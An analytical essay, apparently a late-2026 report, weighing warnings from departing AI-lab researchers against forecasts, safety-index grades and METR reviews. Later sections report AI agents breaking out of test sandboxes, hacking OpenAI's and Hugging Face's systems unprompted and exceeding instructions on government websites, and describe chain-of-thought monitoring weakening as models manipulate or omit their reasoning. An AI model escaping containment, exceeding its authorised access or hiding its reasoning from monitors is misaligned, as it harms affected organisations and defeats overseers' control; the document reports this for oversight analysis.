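The second and third guardrails would address complaints from several of those who left, including Brundage's that the companies write their own rules. The first is much harder, because countries could agree to it without knowing how to comply. The government's AI Security Institute told Burnham, in a letter dated the day before his announcement, that there were "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*). The letter amounts to an official version of Adler's claim that no lab has a solution to alignment.

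It is also unclear how anyone would check compliance. Brundage pointed out that arms control agreements often fail because a country can't prove it is complying without revealing its secrets, and AI labs have the same problem with their models. Britain, at least, is preparing. It plans to publish details of possible standards before the G20 next meets, in Miami, and has offered other countries its institute's expertise. Its latest Budget put another £500 million into a group of projects that includes testing frontier AI and protecting hospitals and councils from cyberattacks. But the Compact was still only a proposal in early December 2026, and the members who would have to sign it had just agreed to be wary of new regulators.

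### A future with less work

Brundage thought AI could end the obligation to work for a living, and that this was one of the best reasons to build it. He also worried about people who desperately want work in the meantime, and about society stagnating once nobody needs to do anything. He wrote that the world was not prepared for such a future "politically, culturally, or otherwise".

The G20 has addressed part of this. Its September objectives (G20 (2026)) encourage members to share information on how AI is changing occupations, and support partnerships between government and business that help workers learn new skills. These measures are voluntary, and they address a different problem from the one Brundage described. Retraining helps workers move from jobs that AI has taken to jobs that it hasn't, so it works only while there are enough of the latter.

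If there is much less work, the difficult questions are who receives the income and how governments raise money when fewer people earn wages. Brundage asked how a tax on robots would compare with a tax on computing power, or whether AI simply made existing kinds of taxation more urgent. The G20's objectives on skills do not help answer those questions. Of the five gaps, this one has probably closed the least, though the world may also have the most time to close it.

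### Sharma's "world in peril"

Brundage's gaps are specific enough that anyone can check a budget to see whether they remain. Mrinank Sharma's letter of February 2026, which he republished in *Why I Left Anthropic*, is much more general. He told his colleagues that the world was in peril from "a whole series of interconnected crises", not only from AI or bioweapons. In a footnote, he noted that some people call this the "poly-crisis". He thought humanity was approaching a threshold where its wisdom would have to grow "in equal measure" to its power to affect the world.

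Futurism's *Doom and Gloom* called the letter "painfully devoid of specifics", which is harsh but accurate. Sharma did not say who had to become wiser, how to measure wisdom or when the threshold would arrive. Somebody could have written the same sentences in 1962 or 2020 and found readers who agreed. No outcome over the next ten years would count against him, because he could explain a good or bad one by saying that wisdom had or hadn't kept up.

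Sharma's claim may be true even though it can't be tested, and it contains at least one idea that is absent from Brundage's list of separate gaps. If the crises are connected, a government that could handle any one of them might fail when several arrive together. Ministers dealing with a war or a pandemic have less time for AI, and AI could make either one worse. Sharma had a practical reason to think about such combinations, because at Anthropic he had developed defences against terrorists using AI to make biological weapons.

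Sharma also made a narrower claim in the letter, that people at Anthropic "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". He wrote that he had seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, both in himself and in the company. Because this is testimony about one employer, it is in principle the easiest part of his warning to check. He had written about it in more detail in two internal documents, one of them on transparency and accountability, but said that confidentiality agreements prevented him from sharing them with the public.

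### The case that AI is normal technology

All these complaints assume that the world ought to be ready before powerful AI arrives. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the picture behind that assumption. They object to treating AI as something like a separate species, and compare it to electricity and the internet, which they count as normal even though both changed nearly everything. They mean "normal technology" as a description of AI now, a prediction about its foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat it.

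The prediction depends on distinguishing invention, innovation and diffusion, which a review in Jotwell illustrates with legal software. Training a better language model is invention, building a legal research tool on top of it is innovation, and persuading law firms to use the tool widely is diffusion. Most headlines are about invention, but most of the effects on society come from diffusion, which is slow because firms have to reorganise, staff have to learn, and regulators and insurers have to be satisfied. Narayanan and Kapoor think that in fields where mistakes are dangerous, diffusion lags decades behind what the technology can do.

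The essay's main analogy is electricity. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained fairly little until they redesigned the whole factory around it, which took a generation. If AI follows the same course, institutions will have time to adapt as problems appear, and nobody needs to be ready on the day a lab invents something. According to a course page from Aalborg University, Denmark could then mostly adapt its existing regulation. The G20 reached a similar position in September 2026.

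Narayanan and Kapoor returned to the argument in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* in September 2025, after disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-5 had warmed many people to their view. They found this strange, and asked how good a person's evidence could have been if one product changed their mind about where AI is heading. They now describe the dispute as a clash of worldviews, each of which can seem obvious to those who hold it.

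Narayanan and Kapoor are consistent in this, and the same reasoning also applies in the other direction. Hammond, in *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team*, points out that frontier models now make mathematical discoveries worthy of a Fields Medal in an afternoon, for a few hundred dollars, and calls superintelligence "an urgent question of national readiness". Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that a mathematical discovery is an invention and shows little about diffusion. They should be moved by evidence of how quickly people hand over important decisions to AI and how much checking they do.

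### Where slow adoption does not help

Replying to the essay in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens suspects that it is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be so, but it doesn't make the essay wrong. A better reply is that some of the worst harms don't depend on diffusion, so slow diffusion doesn't protect people from them.

An organization can be harmed by AI-enabled cyberattacks even if it hasn't adopted AI itself. A hospital that takes 20 years to adopt AI could still lose its records next week to an attacker who uses it. OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's systems without its permission. Burnham said that the speed and nature of a recent attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions suggested that AI tools had enabled it, although the investigation was still under way.

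The labs are the other exception, because they adopt their own inventions almost at once. Faisal, citing the AI Security Institute's letter, reports that OpenAI valued its research agents' work in September 2026 at roughly twice what it paid its researchers, excluding stock, and that Anthropic put the AI-led portion of its research and development at 26%. No regulator, insurer or cautious customer slows this adoption. If AI does come to improve itself with little human direction, it will happen inside these companies.

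Narayanan and Kapoor have a partial answer, since defenders can use AI too, and even a brilliant automated researcher has to wait for experiments to finish. They also take catastrophic risks seriously, and Narayanan's slides for a talk on the paper include the question of how prepared we are for them. But institutions that need decades to change are no help against a danger that can arise before they do. The paper is most persuasive about jobs, courts and hospitals, and least persuasive about what happens inside a lab, which is where the departing researchers' warnings mostly come from. Brundage's fears about work may therefore take longer to come true than he expected.

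### Whether anyone has ever been ready

Probably no society has been ready for a general-purpose technology when it arrived. The Liverpool and Manchester Railway opened in 1830, and on its first day a train fatally injured a member of parliament. Britain appointed its first railway inspectors in 1840. Americans were buying the Model T in 1908, but the federal agency that crash-tests cars dates from 1970.

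This partly excuses governments. If "not ready" describes every society that faced a large new technology, it is a weak accusation, and most of those societies became richer. Brundage used railways and electricity to make a different point, that policy had to spread their benefits.

The precedents are less comforting because people caught up by learning from accidents, which were usually local, so people elsewhere survived to write safety rules. If an AI failure could be permanent and worldwide, Robinson's objection to trial and error at OpenAI also applies to whole countries.

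COVID is a closer comparison than railways, and Brundage mentioned it too. It came after many warnings about pandemic preparedness. He took this as a sign that most policymakers won't act until a problem feels urgent, and he had changed his mind about the value of forecasting AI for that reason. Countries have only weeks to adapt to a pandemic, so the stockpiles and laboratories they start with matter a great deal.

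Full readiness is too much to expect of any government, but governments can prepare to learn quickly by having people test the systems, getting incident reports promptly, and making the results available to others. Narayanan and Kapoor's position depends on this as much as Brundage's does, because institutions can't adapt to problems they never hear about. An American testing centre with no permanent leader and no published reports is therefore a serious gap, even if AI turns out to be as normal a technology as electricity.

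## Whether the warnings describe the present or predict the future

The departing researchers switch freely between describing the present and predicting the future, sometimes within a paragraph. Readers can check today whether the American testing centre has a permanent director, but they cannot yet check whether OpenAI will have working safeguards when it hands its research over to AI.

### Three kinds of claim

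A present-state claim is that someone is not ready now. A trajectory claim is that present efforts will not make them ready in time if nothing changes. A forecast is that they will not be ready when AI of a given capability arrives, and it includes a date or a probability.

| Kind of claim | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Present-state | Brundage, about every frontier lab and the world. Kokotajlo in August 2024, about OpenAI. Adler, about alignment "today". Robinson, about how careful AI companies are |
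| Trajectory | Leike, about OpenAI's course. Campbell, with a "might". Adler, about the effect of racing. Chughtai, about capabilities outpacing alignment |
| Forecast | Coxon, about the end of 2027. Kokotajlo, in work he published after leaving |

Adler is in two rows because he said both that no lab had a solution and that racing made it less likely anyone would find one in time. Sharma is hard to place in any row because the threshold he described has no date.

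Neither forecast is complete. Coxon gave a date but no probability. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which Kokotajlo co-wrote, gives probabilities for when certain kinds of AI will arrive. Its only statement about whether companies will be ready is that they are "not on track" to align an AI that could replace their researchers.

### Why "not ready" can be harmless

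The claim that nobody is ready for AGI is about the present. It becomes alarming only when combined with a prediction about when AGI will arrive. No country is ready to police a city on Mars either, but this causes little alarm because no such city is expected soon.

Kokotajlo's changing forecasts show how much this matters. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group he joined after leaving OpenAI, reviews them in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. A forecast he made in 2018 suggests that his median date for AGI, the date by which he thought it had an even chance of having arrived, was then around 2070. By December 2022 it was 2027. "No company is ready for AGI" was true in both years, but in 2018 he would have thought the companies had half a century to prepare, and in 2022 about five years.

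Few people at the labs would now dispute that nobody is ready today. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki wrote in September 2026 that he was concerned "no one is prepared" for machine intelligence to keep rising this fast. To Vima reported his remark and said that OpenAI had just told reporters its latest model represented AGI. If OpenAI is right, being unready for AGI means being unready for something that already exists. Kokotajlo's group defines AGI more strictly, as AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually every cognitive task, and does not think anyone has built it yet.

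Claims about a company's trajectory are more worrying, but they depend on an unstated assumption about timing. When Leike doubted that OpenAI was on course, he must have had some idea of when it needed to be ready. Someone who expected the same AI twenty years later could have agreed with everything he said about OpenAI's computing power and still thought the company had plenty of time.

### Putting a number on it

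A proper forecast combines a view about arrival with a view about safeguards. For each possible arrival date, multiply the chance that the AI arrives then by the chance that safeguards are not in place by then, and add up the results:

P(unready at arrival) = Σ P(arrival at *t*) × [1 − P(ready by *t*, given arrival at *t*)]

The figures below are invented.

| Arrival | Chance of arrival then | Chance that safeguards are in place | Contribution to the total |
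|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 |
| 2029 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 |
| 2032 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 |

The total is 0.67, so on these figures there is a two-in-three chance that the AI arrives before the safeguards do. If the AI arrives two years later, in 2029, 2031 or 2034, and the chances of readiness by then are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, the contributions become 0.21, 0.20 and 0.09, and the total falls to 0.50. Raising the chance of readiness by 0.17 at each of the original dates would lower the total by the same amount.

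The formula does not include anyone's readiness today, which matters only as evidence about readiness later. Two people can also agree completely about the safeguards and still disagree about how alarmed to be. If both accept the table's figures for readiness, the one sure the AI will arrive in 2027 gets 0.9, and the one sure it will arrive in 2032 gets 0.4.

The total is not the chance of a catastrophe, because an unready lab may be lucky, or the AI may turn out to be easier to control than people feared. The arrival chances also add up to 1, which assumes the AI arrives by 2032. Anyone who doubts that would assign some probability to later dates, when readiness would presumably be higher.

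### Why arrival and readiness are connected

Estimating the arrival date and the chance of readiness separately and then multiplying them would be a mistake, because the same causes affect both. If AGI arrives in 2027, the most likely reason is that the labs raced, and labs that race have less time for safety work, so readiness would be worse than a year of ordinary preparation would suggest. Security would also be worse. Lifland and his co-authors think that if a lab soon trains an AI that can replace its researchers, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe.

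Fast progress can also increase readiness, because it sometimes frightens people into preparing. In the thread that Revkin reproduces, Coxon described the Hugging Face attack as a "warning shot" of this kind. Labs could also make AGI's arrival depend on readiness by refusing to train the next system until the safeguards exist, which is roughly what OpenAI says it does.

The benefit of a delay depends on its cause. If a chip shortage delayed the labs by two years and they spent the time looking for ways around it, readiness at the new dates might still be 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and the total would stay at 0.67. If the labs agreed to wait and used the time for alignment, the total could fall well below 0.50. The racing effect is probably stronger at the moment, since no lab has paused for more than a few weeks.

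### Coxon's two dates

Coxon's most quoted sentence was that AI's own builders sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He was reporting what other people believe, not making a prediction himself, and by his account they believe only that this *could* happen. His sentence will not become false if everyone is alive in January 2030, though a survey of researchers in 2026 could count against it.

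Retellings also tend to change the date. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) summarized the warnings of Coxon and two colleagues as being about "this decade", but one of the colleagues, Evan Hubinger, had given an estimate for the next ten years.

In his Wall Street Journal interview, Coxon gave his own view and a nearer date. He thought the world was on track for many of the most aggressive scenarios, in which "by the end of next year [2027] things could be out of control already". *Anthropic Researcher Quits* (Gonzales, 2026) cites a Wired interview in which he said colleagues had called the next year or two "crunch time for humanity". He was more concerned about future systems than about those already in use.

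This is closer to a forecast, but "could" and "out of control" are both vague. The warning might cover a model that escaped its limits for an afternoon, or only a permanent loss of human control. Fortune (2026) complained that his post left the public anxious and unsure what to do next. The post would have been more useful, though less widely read, if he had named an event he expected by a certain month and given its probability.

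### *AI 2027* and its revisions

Kokotajlo has done much more forecasting than anyone else who left. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published in April 2025, describes the next few years in dated episodes. In the scenario, AI takes over all of a leading company's coding and then advances to superintelligence, both in 2027. The scenario has two endings, one in which the race continues and one in which the developers slow down.

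Kokotajlo and his co-authors on *AI 2027* considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, but their medians were later. The title gave many people the impression that they were confident about 2027. The most likely year and the median can easily differ. If someone gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving in 2027, 20% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and spreads the rest over later years, the most likely year is 2027 but the median is 2029. Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028 by the time the scenario came out. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, co-author Scott Alexander suggested treating the scenario as roughly the 80th percentile for speed.

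The later revisions use two further milestones. An automated coder is an AI good enough that a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A superhuman AI researcher is one good enough that the company would rather rely on AI alone than have the world's best human researchers and no AI.

| Date of forecast | What Kokotajlo expected |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI: median 2028, most likely year 2027 |
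| August 2025 | AGI: median at the end of 2029 |
| November 2025 | AGI: around 2030, with "lots of uncertainty" |
| January 2026 | AGI: median December 2030. Automated coder: late 2029 |
| April 2026 | AGI: about a year and a half sooner than in January. Automated coder: mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder: median November 2027. Superhuman AI researcher: an even chance before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher: likely in 2027. AGI: a 35% to 65% chance before 2028, across the team |

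Newspapers noticed when the forecast dates moved later. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* contrasted 2027 with a new expectation that AI would code autonomously in the early 2030s. The AI Futures Project objected that such articles had compared the most likely year in the old forecast with the median in a new one, and had mistaken Eli Lifland's settings in their model for those of his colleague Kokotajlo. The objection is fair, but Kokotajlo's median for AGI did move later, by about two and a half years in nine months.

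It then moved back in April, a change that AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributed to faster progress in coding agents than the group had expected. It is reasonable for forecasters to change their minds when the evidence changes, but anyone who planned around a single row of the table would have had to replan within months.

The forecasters' full ranges show their uncertainty better than their medians do. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), published in August, gives full distributions for when the automated coder will arrive. Kokotajlo gave it a 10% chance of arriving by January 2027 and a 90% chance by April 2030. Lifland, who helped build the same model and looked at the same evidence, had a median of January 2030 and did not reach 90% until 2070.

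### How the predictions look in December 2026

The main events predicted in *AI 2027* are not due yet, but many of its smaller predictions are. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked those for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. *AI 2027* predicted that by mid-2025 the best model would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, but the actual best was 74.5%. It predicted annualised revenue of $18 billion for OpenAI, which reached about $20 billion. Overall, progress on the measures they could check was about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later revised to about 75%.

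They were grading their own predictions, and a critic at Second Thoughts pointed out that the 65% average came mainly from things like benchmark scores and data centre construction. For uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up the work of building AI, the actual figure was only 17% of the prediction. Uplift matters most because the whole scenario depends on AI speeding up its own development. A reply on the same site noted that the labs' revenue had since overtaken the prediction, which at least suggests that customers find the models useful.

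By August the AI Futures Project put the overall pace at 70% to 90%, but it also listed some misses. China had not merged its AI projects into one national effort, which the scenario had predicted by mid-2026. The group also conceded that it had overestimated the labs' security, the one prediction directly about readiness. In the scenario, the leading lab can by then protect itself against criminal gangs and disloyal staff, but the real OpenAI and Anthropic could not yet secure themselves against their own AI agents.

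The evidence on uplift changed in November. METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic studying how much AI was accelerating the company's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

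From this, Kokotajlo's group calculated that AI alone was multiplying the pace of progress by about 1.7, which is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Under their own model, the chance of a speedup that large by November was less than 4%. This study was the biggest of many reasons they moved their dates forward.

A lot depends on the estimated speedup in AI research, which ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when models from other labs are included. Readers cannot check much of this estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The measure also differs slightly from the one that stood at 17%, so the increase is probably smaller than it looks. Still, if the middle of the range is right, the forecasters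 who expected AI to speed up AI research have done better than those who thought the idea fanciful.

In an older forecast, made in February 2024 while he was still at OpenAI, Kokotajlo gave AGI an even chance of arriving within about three years. That period is nearly over, and AGI by his strict definition probably won't arrive in time, since his group now thinks it may well not arrive before 2028. This would count against him only slightly, because a forecast made at even odds should be wrong half the time.

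It is too early to judge whether Coxon's date was right. Self-improvement, his main worry, does seem to have begun in a limited way, but the same can't be said of loss of control. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that its models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe.

### Whether such a warning can ever be wrong

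A sceptic may fairly ask what would ever show that the people who gave the warnings were wrong. If something terrible happens, they will have been right. If very powerful AI has arrived by 2032 and nothing terrible has happened, they can still say that the labs listened.

Programmers spent years fixing the Year 2000 bug in software that stored the year as two digits. Very little broke on 1 January 2000, and people still argue about whether the repairs prevented failures or the danger was exaggerated. Some countries did far less repair work than others and also had few failures, which counts against the direst predictions.

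The same approach works for AI. A warning can be credited with a good outcome only if people acted because of it and their action was big enough to explain the outcome. A two-week pause in August 2026, for example, cannot explain a three-year delay in AGI. If labs and governments impose strict limits in 2027 and the AI then proves safe, nobody will know for certain what would have happened without the limits, but if they carry on much as before and it still proves safe, the warnings were wrong.

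Since August, Kokotajlo's group has made its forecasts conditional on AI development going as fast as technically feasible. The condition could excuse a wrong forecast, but the group announced it in advance, and outsiders would notice a slowdown large enough to affect the forecasts.

If a forecast of extinction came true, nobody would be left to confirm it. Survival is also weaker evidence against such a forecast than it feels. Someone who thinks the risk of extinction by 2030 is equally likely to be 10% or zero should, on reaching 2030 alive, still give the 10% view a probability of about 47% (0.45 divided by 0.95). Smaller predictions about what will happen along the way are therefore very valuable, because people can check them.

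#### What would count against each kind of claim

A claim about the present is the easiest to refute. The claim that a lab is unready for its research agents would be false if outside assessors with an employee's access found that the lab could contain the agents, detect when they misbehave and stop them. Adler's claim would fail if a lab showed that its alignment method still worked on models much more capable than the ones used to develop it.

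Testing a claim about trajectory requires measuring the gap at two dates to see whether it is closing. One measure would be serious incidents per million hours of agents' work, if the labs published it. A falling rate would count against Chughtai's view that alignment is losing ground, provided that the damage per incident was not rising faster than the rate was falling. But if OpenAI had given Leike's team its promised computing power the week after he left, that would not have shown that he was wrong, because he was describing the course the company was on before.

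A forecast can be wrong about when AGI will arrive or about whether people will be ready, and reviews of failed forecasts should record which. Vague forecasts can't be tested on either point, and people who give warnings aren't the only ones who make them. Anthropic has predicted powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to make that prediction more precise before anyone could test it, and put the chance of it coming true at around 6%. The paper gives the company some credit for predicting anything, but describes the lack of intermediate predictions as regrettable.

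Kokotajlo's August forecast implies some predictions that can be checked early. In the simplest version of his method, he estimated that AI made coding at the labs twice as fast, and that the speedup minus 1 doubled every five months. He thought an automated coder would correspond to a speedup of 20 times. The speedup minus 1 would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about four and a quarter doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028. On that path, the speedup should be about 3 times by mid-January 2027 and 5 times by mid-June. If it is still 2 times in June, his dates are too early.

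The speedup from AI is hard to measure. One METR study found a speedup of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, which METR thought was too low because the developers who found AI most useful were less likely to take part. Anthropic staff surveyed in April estimated a speedup of about 4 times. With estimates that far apart, both sides could claim to have won in June.

Even a company's own threshold can be open to dispute. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for when AI has dramatically accelerated progress, to roughly twice the earlier pace. The company told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, read the same policy alongside METR's findings and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed it.

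## What the evidence shows about the labs' preparation

If Anthropic and its readers can disagree about whether the company has crossed its own threshold, someone else needs to check how well the labs are prepared. The researchers who left can't do that either, because their warnings are the claim being checked.

### Report cards

For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven outside experts graded nine AI companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The panel included Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, and David Krueger, a founding research director of Britain's AI Security Institute. The area closest to the departing researchers' concerns is "existential safety", which covers how a company is preparing for extreme risks from much more capable AI.

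| Company | Overall grade | Overall score | Existential safety | Overall grade in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | D+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | D+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | D | C |

The other six companies, including Meta and xAI, all got an F for existential safety. The Future of Life Institute wrote that no company exceeds a C− in this area, which is true but makes the grades sound better than they are, because the highest in its table is a D+. The panel used the American scale, on which an A is worth 4 points and a D+ is worth 1.3. OpenAI's overall grade fell from C+ to C, but the drop looks worse than it is, since 2.3 points would have been enough for a C+.

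The panel gave the labs credit for some measures, such as Google DeepMind's commitments on monitoring, but judged their efforts as a whole "entirely inadequate". Panelists also questioned two methods that the labs rely on heavily, interpretability (studying a model's internal workings to find out what it is doing) and chain-of-thought monitoring (reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts). They objected that "detection is not prevention", because a lab that catches a model planning to break a rule still has to stop it, and still has a model that makes such plans.

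Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the grades rest largely on public policies, research, press reports and company disclosures, along with a survey that five of the nine companies completed. A lab could therefore score well by publishing a careful policy that its staff ignore, while one that worked carefully but published little would score badly. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* adds that the scores don't certify how safely any particular model performs.

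The institute isn't neutral either. It called for a six-month pause in 2023, and Krueger described the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans as "scandalous". The institute publishes only the average of the panel's grades, so readers can't tell whether one or two harsh graders lowered a company's result.

These problems matter less for existential safety than for an area like security, where a lab has good reasons to keep its precautions secret. A lab that knew how to align a superintelligence would want everyone to know. So the low grades for existential safety probably do reflect a lack of plans, although the difference between a D and a D+ means very little. The panel's evidence also stops on 3 June 2026, so it leaves out the worst incidents of the year and most of what the labs did about them.

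### Low risk now, no plan for later

Another kind of review has produced much more reassuring results. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed whether the company's deployed models might act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe, and put the risk at "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic released the report with an internal review and an independent one by METR. When METR later reviewed the company's assessment of its mid-July 2026 models, the wording was "low" rather than "very low", but that assessment was about automated research, which isn't quite the same danger.

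METR's low risk rating and the Index panel's D+ can both be right, because METR was judging the harm that existing models might do, while the panel was judging plans for models that don't exist yet. A low risk from today's models doesn't show that the labs are prepared for later ones.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, holds both views. He was one of the two internal reviewers of the 2025 report, and The Straits Times reports that in September 2026 he still described the risk from current models as low. But in the same exchange he backed Jacob Coxon's resignation thread and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", as Stanciuc quotes him, and that the company was "not clearly on track" to solve it.

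The 10% figure is the least informative part of the post, though it got most of the attention. As Stanciuc points out, it was a personal estimate, not a company forecast, nobody can measure the probability of an unprecedented event, and plenty of serious researchers give a far lower figure. Still, the estimate isn't eccentric. Nolan compares it with a 2022 survey in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction or something as severe, and 10% when asked specifically about losing control of advanced AI.

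Hubinger's remarks about the plan are better evidence, because he would know from his own job whether Anthropic has a plan for aligning superintelligence, and he had nothing obvious to gain by saying it didn't. "Not clearly on track" also goes further than Miles Brundage did in 2024, when he left open whether the labs would be ready in time. The phrase is still cautious, since someone who is not clearly on track may get there anyway.

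Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, posted a response to Coxon and said he was speaking only for himself. According to Nolan, he wrote that nobody could yet align such systems dependably, and that researchers had "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". He also claimed that more senior employees are more worried. That is his impression of his colleagues, and an anonymous staff survey could test it quite easily.

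### What the labs' leaders concede

Brundage said in 2024 that OpenAI's leaders would not find his warning controversial. The best support for this is *An Alien Mind* (2026), an essay that Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published two days before Coxon resigned. He conceded that nobody was prepared and explained why the existing methods fall short. His explanation also clarifies what Marks meant by nudging.

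One of the two ways Pachocki describes of training a model to behave well is to reward good behaviour while the model learns to complete tasks, usually by having another AI compare its actions with a written set of principles. This works well on average, but it depends on the training covering enough situations and on the model applying the lesson to new ones. At Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents followed a rule against manipulating people but did other things that plainly went against the spirit of what they had learned elsewhere.

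Alternatively, a lab can steer the model towards the well-behaved characters in the human writing it learned from. But if the lab then trains the model hard on very difficult goals, the model may bend its principles to reach them while its reasoning still sounds principled.

Since neither method is reliable, OpenAI depends heavily on checking the results. It has mainly relied on chain-of-thought monitoring, in which it rewards a model for its results and never for how its reasoning looks, so that training gives the model no direct incentive to hide a bad intention. But Pachocki reported that OpenAI's ability to rely on this was "progressively diminishing". A model's reasoning is now mixed with messages to people and other AIs, which the company has to supervise. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and at solving problems without writing any reasoning down. He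 hopes to repair the method or combine it with detectors that examine the network's internals, and he does not think the difficulties are insurmountable.

Other leaders have made weaker concessions. Sam Altman told a newsletter that OpenAI's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Amodei (2026) wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that "we are considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023", but someone could accept this and still think Anthropic was well prepared. Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment signed the July letter on pacing, which is an even weaker concession.

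Brundage's claim is now close to OpenAI's official position. This doesn't prove that the company's leaders agreed with him in October 2024, since they may have changed their minds after seeing their own agents break into another company.

Some researchers disagree and now think the field is most of the way to solving alignment, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, which argues against them. They have a point. In 2019, leading researchers were still debating whether an AI could ever understand human values, and today's language models discuss those values fluently. But understanding what people want is only part of alignment. The agents at Hugging Face broke into a company even though they could presumably have explained why that was wrong.

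### The incidents and pauses of 2026

In July 2026, during an internal test of their hacking abilities, OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of the company's own research systems and of Hugging Face's. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models were running with reduced safeguards so the company could measure their full abilities. This partly excuses the failure, since a released model would have had more restrictions, but with the other safeguards reduced, OpenAI was relying on the isolation.

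PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of testing environments. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* adds Meta to the list. Google DeepMind's absence from the list could mean that it contains its models better, looks less hard for break-outs, or publishes less.

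OpenAI responded by stopping its frontier models from running code or using internet-capable tools in its research clusters, and then cleared each kind of work separately. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) discloses that OpenAI also halted reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when it published the post on 18 August.

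According to Axios, Anthropic's position at that point was that its guardrails prevented the sort of misbehaviour that might require such a pause. Within two weeks, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026) reported that the company had paused some training as well. *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) specifies that this was also reinforcement learning. Anthropic had separately suspended outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models for about a month and resumed them with stricter safeguards, according to *Anthropic resumes external AI model testing after security breach incidents* (The News International, 2026). For the question of readiness, the change of position may matter more than the pause, because a company that many people consider the most careful in the industry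 had been wrong about how well its precautions were working.

OpenAI paused training again from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that the company had also just disclosed that its agents went beyond their instructions on federal government websites several times over the summer. OpenAI said it expected to "hit pause" again as AI develops.

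Anthropic followed on 30 November with a delay to the training of its latest model. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Delays the Training of Its Latest AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026) puts the delay at six weeks or more, and Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Dario Amodei as willing to extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". If the tasks that AI can complete keep doubling in length every four months, rivals' models will handle tasks about 27% longer by the end of those six weeks. That is a real disadvantage, and Anthropic accepted it nine months after dropping its pause pledge. Labs may evidently pause without having promised to, but outsiders can't rely on them to do so.

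### OpenAI's new safeguards

Before a lab hands its research to AI agents, it has to be able to limit, check and stop them. OpenAI has made more progress on limiting and stopping agents than on checking them. It set out its new rules on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) covers in detail.

OpenAI now trains each frontier model in a restricted environment inside a virtual machine, and a further boundary cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. To find holes, staff continually have teams of the company's strongest models try to break out. After the September incident, OpenAI also added blocks in two independent layers, the kind of redundancy David Robinson asked for when he left a few days later.

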